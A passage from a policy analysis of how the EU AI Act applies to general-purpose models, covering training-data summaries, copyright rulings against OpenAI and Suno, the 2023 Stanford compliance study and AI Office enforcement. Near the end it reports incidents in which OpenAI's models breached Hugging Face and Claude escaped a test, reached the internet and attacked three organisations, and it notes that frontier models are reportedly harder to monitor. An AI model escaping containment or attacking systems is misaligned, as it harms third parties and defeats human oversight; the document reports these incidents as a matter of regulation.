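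A provider can also avoid the domain list by relying on Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so the provider gives its name and a link. That is reasonable if the provider also states which edition it used, because anyone can then search the archive.

The Commission decided that a "summary" could not mean a list of individual works, and that the details of how companies select and mix data deserved protection. It recommends, but does not require, that companies tell right holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it won't investigate whether a particular work was in the data. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission nevertheless expects the summaries to help right holders assess whether companies have met the conditions for lawful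 mining. Right holders can do this only to a limited extent, because they have to rely on the provider's own description of its measures.

A provider must publish the summary on its website by the time the model goes on the EU market, and alongside the model on all its public distribution channels. For models released before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. If the provider of an older model can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, it must say so and explain why. When a provider trains a model further on new data, it should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

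### What providers have published

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* examined the first models that OpenAI, Google and Mistral released under the new rules. It found very brief descriptions of the training data in the documents accompanying GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and a short section in Mistral's technical documentation. None of these came close to meeting the template. The Commission could not yet impose fines, and Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of this.

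Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss National AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. The researchers found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also graded a similar document that Microsoft had published for its Phi-4 model.

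They scored each document on 242 weighted questions, such as whether the provider had given its name and whether a field was clear. They combined the scores into a transparency grade, for how clearly and completely the provider had filled in the form, and a usefulness grade, for how easily people could find, understand and act on the information. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, did best with an A and an A+. Microsoft's got a D and an F. In response to the template's question about whether it had trained on data it had crawled, Microsoft wrote that it followed all relevant laws on personal information.

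Grading Phi-4 was unfair in one respect, because Microsoft released it before August 2025 and so has until 2027 to publish a summary. The grades also favor models with simple training data. Bria got high marks, but it reported training only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

More summaries appeared once the Commission could enforce the duty. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group where two of the researchers work, counted 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It gave most of them a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the template requires this. Most used Common Crawl without stating which edition, so nobody could search the right archive. Some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers, and a website owner needs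 a crawler's name to block it individually.

By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running table, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The top thirteen came from small companies, research projects and public bodies, most of them European. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but didn't have one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. It calls that list preliminary, and a provider might argue that another model's summary covers some of them.

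The large developers probably gave vague answers because they fear lawsuits and competitors, but the template already takes this into account by letting them keep their licences, data mix and smaller datasets private. The Commission weighed those interests and decided that developers should disclose crawler names and domain lists.

### The Code's copyright chapter

The Code of Practice's copyright chapter, which any provider can sign, sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Signatories promise to:

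- put their policy in a single document, keep it up to date and assign responsibility for it within the company
- avoid bypassing paywalls and other technical protections when they crawl the web, and exclude websites that courts or authorities have found to be persistent, commercial-scale infringers
- follow robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone, and other appropriate machine-readable opt-outs
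- take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- name a contact for right holders and deal with their complaints

The promise on output restores a small part of Parliament's safeguard against unlawful content, for copyright only. The promises on crawling apply when a signatory crawls the web or has someone do it on its behalf. A company that downloads an existing dataset still has to comply with copyright law, but the chapter gives it much less guidance. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that its copyright policy is adequate.

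### The courts

Neither paragraph 4(c) nor Article 53 settles whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. Most early EU court rulings on this question have come from Munich, where GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, has sued AI companies.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce them almost word for word. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the text could be recovered from their parameters, and that this was a form of copying. It held that the mining exception covered copies made to analyse a work, but not copies that stayed in the finished model. The judgment was open to appeal, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

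GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, against the American music generator Suno, as *Gema setzt sich vor Gericht gegen KI-Musikgenerator Suno durch* (2026) reports. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in The Freelance, from a British journalists' union, describes the reasoning. The court compared memorisation to storing a song as an MP3 file, which loses some of the sound but is still a copy. It also found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube, so it never had lawful access to them. Because the training took place in the United States, the court judged it under American law, including 30 pages on the US doctrine of fair use. Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

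The Suno judgment shows how much depends on recital 106, which covers training abroad. Copyright law required the German court to apply American rules to training done in the United States, although under the recital Suno should have respected European opt-outs wherever it trained.

The EU's Court of Justice has its first case on generative AI, which the Hungarian publisher Like Company brought against Google. Advocate General Szpunar, a member of the Court who advises the judges, gave his view in November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considers that training involves copying protected works but that the mining exception generally covers it. He called these views provisional, and the judges don't have to follow him. His position doesn't necessarily conflict with the Munich rulings, since a court could allow the copies a company makes during training and still object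 to a song that remains in the model.

If the Court agrees with him, opting out will be the main way for authors to refuse, and Article 53 will matter more. But he also advised the Court that the questions on training were inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. GEMA could prove its case by getting the models to repeat famous songs. Models repeat a small publisher's articles much less often, so the publisher needs other evidence. A list of crawled domains might have provided that evidence, at least if the publisher's site was among the top 10%.

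### Proposals to go further

On 10 March 2026, the full Parliament voted to call for new rules protecting creative work from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). Parliament can't propose legislation itself, and the Commission has been consulting on changes to copyright law.

Industry groups mostly want to keep the opt-out and disagree with right holders about how to make it work. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the opt-out balanced but accepts that it needs standard machine-readable notices and clear criteria for a valid reservation. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published on a technology industry association's site, opposes a Commission mandate for particular opt-out tools and prefers international standards. Standard notices would help website owners, but not photographers whose pictures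 other people have reposted.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences can't reach most of the content in training data, because the deals are between the largest developers and the largest right holders. It proposes a collective payment tied to the training of models. Mistral had backed a similar idea earlier that year. Under a collective payment, nobody would have to prove that a company had used a particular poem, but it would still be hard to divide the money fairly without better information on what the models trained on.

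## Could providers comply in 2023, and do they comply now?

When Parliament voted in June 2023, providers were publishing far less about their models than its text would have required. Researchers at Stanford University thought providers could easily have published more, and were probably right. But the researchers didn't test whether anyone could meet the harder duties, such as making a model interpretable.

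Outsiders can check even less today, because providers must now provide most of their documentation to officials and customers rather than the public. The Commission can demand the documents, but by early December 2026 it had publicly done no more than ask questions.

### The Stanford assessment

*Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 15 June 2023, the day after the vote. It identifies 22 requirements for foundation model providers in Parliament's text, about twice the number of duties in Article 28b, presumably because it also counts items from the public register.

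The researchers scored only the 12 requirements that they could judge from public information. Three were about data, two about computing resources, four about the model itself and three about its deployment. The ten they left out included "a few of the most substantive requirements". The researchers explained that companies disclosed too little for an outsider to judge these, and that there were no established standards to judge them by, but they did not give a separate reason for each omission.

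They then graded ten major providers, each on its flagship model. They wrote a rubric for each requirement with marks from 0 to 4, so the highest possible total was 48. The two lead authors scored all the providers independently, and all four authors settled the final marks in discussion.

The two scorers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two people reach, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If chance alone would have made them agree on 30% of the marks, a kappa of 0.74 means they agreed on about 82% (0.30 + 0.74 × 0.70). They evidently applied the rubric in much the same way, but they had written it themselves, so their agreement is no evidence that a court would have read the law as they did.

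The totals in the table's first four rows come from Tech Brew's news report *Stanford*, and those in the last two come from Axios' news report *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*.

| Provider | Model | Release | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and BigScience | BLOOM | Open | 36 |
| Google | PaLM 2 | Closed | 27 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Closed | 25 |
| Meta | LLaMA | Open | 21 |
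| Anthropic | Claude | Closed | 7 |
| Aleph Alpha | Luminous | Closed | 5 |

A third company, AI21 Labs, also scored less than 25%. BLOOM, which Hugging Face built with the BigScience research collaboration, was the only model to reach 75%.

#### Where providers did badly

Many providers got 0 or 1 in four areas:

- **Copyright.** Few disclosed anything about the copyright status of their training data.
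- **Energy.** Providers reported energy use and emissions inconsistently, and researchers disagreed about how to measure them.
- **Risk mitigation.** Many providers listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them or whether it had worked. None explained why it could not mitigate the remaining risks, as the public register would have required.
- **Evaluation.** Providers rarely measured how easily people could misuse a model, or how well its answers held up when the questions changed slightly.

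Kevin Klyman, a lead author, told Axios that the missing evidence on mitigation worried him most, because "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are".

The results also differed by how a provider released its model. EleutherAI, which publishes its models, got 19 of 20 marks for data and computing resources. Google got 11 of 12 for deployment. Groups that publish their models tend to value openness and have fewer secrets to protect, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can see and control how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues described the advantage of closed models as being in deployment, though Axios reported it as "risk mitigation".

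### Was compliance feasible?

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that it was "currently feasible" for providers to comply. Their main evidence was that the higher of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's marks on each of the 12 requirements added up to 42 out of 48, or 87.5%.

Most of the combined score of 42 comes from Hugging Face's BLOOM, which scored 36 on its own. OpenAI's GPT-4 added only six marks, on the requirements where it did better. BLOOM was ahead by a total of 17 marks on the others.

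One provider might not have been able to earn both sets of marks. OpenAI could have published the same kinds of information about data and computing power as Hugging Face, since running a model on private servers doesn't prevent that. Hugging Face would have found it harder to earn OpenAI's marks. If GPT-4's six extra marks came from deployment, some may have depended on controlling access to the model, which an open project gives up on release. The researchers accepted that openness made some deployment disclosures harder, but thought open projects could still improve their documentation for downstream companies and their disclosure of AI-generated content.

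For closed providers the obstacles were commercial. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its report on the model, citing competition and safety. Bommasani and colleagues replied that disclosure should be commercially feasible if providers acted together, through industry standards or regulation. This addresses the worry about competition well, because a company loses less by revealing its methods when its rivals must do the same. It addresses copyright less well, because a rule that makes every company describe its training data gives right holders evidence against all of them. The vague summaries that large developers have published since 2025 suggest that they still worry about copyright claims.

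#### What the scores measured

This assessment scored providers on how much they had published, which is different from how far they complied. A company that checked its data carefully but published nothing about those checks would have scored badly. Anthropic's 7 therefore doesn't show that it tested Claude less than other companies tested their models.

The rubric could also be stricter than the law. The researchers marked companies down for not reporting emissions from training, but paragraph 2(d) did not mention publishing figures. The marks had no pass level, and a provider that met eleven duties but ignored the twelfth could still have been fined, so BLOOM's 36 did not mean it was three-quarters compliant.

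The study's main limitation is that it omitted some of the requirements. In a footnote, the researchers wrote that their scores "underestimate the difficulty of compliance with all 22 requirements". Their evidence supports only the claim that providers could have met most of the disclosure duties in 2023 if they had been willing to give up some secrecy. It doesn't show that anyone could have made a large model "appropriately" interpretable or predictable.

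The researchers also cautioned that their reading was "not genuine statutory interpretation" and that the law could still change in the trilogues. They relied on public information and invited the providers to respond. Daniel Zhang, another co-author, told Tech Brew that the draft lacked specifics on enforcement and on how to measure compliance.

They also recommended that the EU require the most influential providers to disclose how people use their models, for example for medical or legal advice. The final Act doesn't require this. Their advice to give enforcement agencies enough technical staff matters more now that most disclosures go to officials.

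### Why outsiders can't repeat the test

In August 2024 the same research group, Stanford CRFM, counted 25 requirements in the final Act that were specific to general-purpose models. Only one, the summary of training content, involved disclosure to the public. If the researchers repeated their 2023 method today, they could check whether a provider had published that summary and how good it was, but almost nothing else that the law requires.

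The Act doesn't give independent researchers access to models either, as Stanford CRFM noted, although the Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to platform data.

#### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere started in October 2023, measures what developers choose to publish. It scores each company on 100 points covering its data, computing power, model, and the model's use and effects. The average score was 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025, when IBM got 95 and xAI and Midjourney each got 14.

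The December 2025 figures date from four months after the model duties began to apply, so the new law had evidently not made companies more open to the public by then. The figures don't show that companies were breaking the law, because the index covers many subjects on which the Act doesn't require them to publish anything. A company can send a complete file to the AI Office and still score poorly. The researchers had also changed some of the questions and added new companies, so part of the fall in scores may come from a harder test.

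### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate way for providers to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha, which ranked last of the six in the table above. Meta had already said it would not sign.

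The list of signatories shows which companies have promised to follow the Code, not whether they do. Meta's refusal to sign isn't evidence of a breach either, because it can comply with the Act in other ways. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

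The separate code on marking AI-generated content had many more signatories, with more than 180 organisations by mid-August 2026, according to 高.

### What developers write on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence so far concerns large companies. Smaller developers usually publish their models on Hugging Face, which built BLOOM and runs the largest platform for sharing models, datasets and demonstration apps.

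For *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold collected every public repository that users had created there up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. They searched the repository cards (the descriptions that owners write), discussions and change logs for mentions of the Act. Two people then sorted the matches by hand and agreed closely (kappa 0.93).

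Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or roughly one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, and 955 of those contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two. Some owners wrote that their model complied, while others told users in the EU that the users were responsible for complying. Few of the statements explained how the owner had complied, so readers could not check most of them.

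In nine cards, the owners claimed that all or part of the Act did not apply. One owner mistook the Commission's guideline of 10^23 operations for a threshold in the Act itself.

Users rarely reported one another for alleged violations. They did so in 15 discussions, but one person started ten of these, and others reported that person as spam in three. The researchers found one clear effect of the law. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, told users that it had withdrawn them partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements".

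These numbers are weak evidence about compliance. The Act doesn't require model cards to mention it, and many of the models on the platform are probably too small or too narrow to count as general-purpose. A provider could have published a compliant training-content summary on its own website without the researchers finding it. The researchers also excluded non-English cards.

The study is better evidence that developers are unsure what applies to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some rely on the open-source exception without meeting its conditions, because earlier researchers had found that many uploads had no licence. They also cite an audit of 100 model cards against the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety and interpretability. The Stanford researchers had found a similar pattern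 among large providers in 2023.

### The AI Office's record

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, as the only supervisor of general-purpose models, has had four main powers, which 高 lists by article. It can:

- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92)
- require a provider to change its practices or take a model off the market (Article 93)
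- fine a provider (Article 101)

The Commission's powers don't yet cover every model. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the rules became enforceable after one year for new models and will become enforceable after two years for models already on the market. The Commission therefore can't enforce them against a model released in 2024 until August 2027.

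#### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects providers to have their documentation ready. He also reports that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

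Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, described the requests to Euractiv two days later. The Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It had chosen developers that had not published the training-content form or had not answered its informal questions. It had also asked some developers of the most advanced models:

- how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model
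- how much access they gave to outside evaluators
- what they did with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitored the use of a model after release

The last question resembles the customer checks that Parliament's drafters cut in spring 2023. The final Act has no such rule, but the Commission can still ask the largest developers how they monitor the use of their models, because a provider that doesn't monitor use will struggle to assess its risks. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators either, but the Code does, so the Commission seems to be asking about the Code's standards as well as the Act's wording.

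Virkkunen added that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. A company that received no request may therefore have been cooperative or not yet a priority. Receiving a request did not necessarily mean that a company had broken the law, though in the copyright cases it had usually failed to publish something or to reply.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

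In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October, so they may not have been among the recipients in August.

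The requests followed incidents in which the companies' models had escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, 高 reports. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but if Benifei was right, officials did not receive it before the breach became public.

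By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

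The Commission may find it hard to prove a breach, because the Act exempts research before release and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had doubted this in October.

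The Commission's reading has some support in Article 55, which requires providers in the upper tier to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development. The reading is easier to apply to a model that was already on the market, or was released later, than to one that was never released. Article 28b would have raised the same difficulty. It required providers to reduce risks throughout development, but Parliament exempted testing before release unless it took place in real-world conditions. Lawyers would have argued over whether an accidental break-in at a real company counted as testing in those conditions.

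#### Can the Commission check the answers?

The information a company gives in answer to a request is still self-reported. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on computing power and evaluation results. Uuk's newsletter summarised the letter in November. Classification has the same problem, since each provider calculates for itself whether its training run passed 10^25 operations.

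The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

Parliament's plan would probably have produced less enforcement by now because it left investigations to national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission of their single contact point for AI supervision, according to a Parliament briefing cited by 高. Those contact points deal with other parts of the Act, and governments might have moved faster if they had also been responsible for the largest AI models. But a country that had not yet named a contact point would have been poorly placed to question OpenAI.
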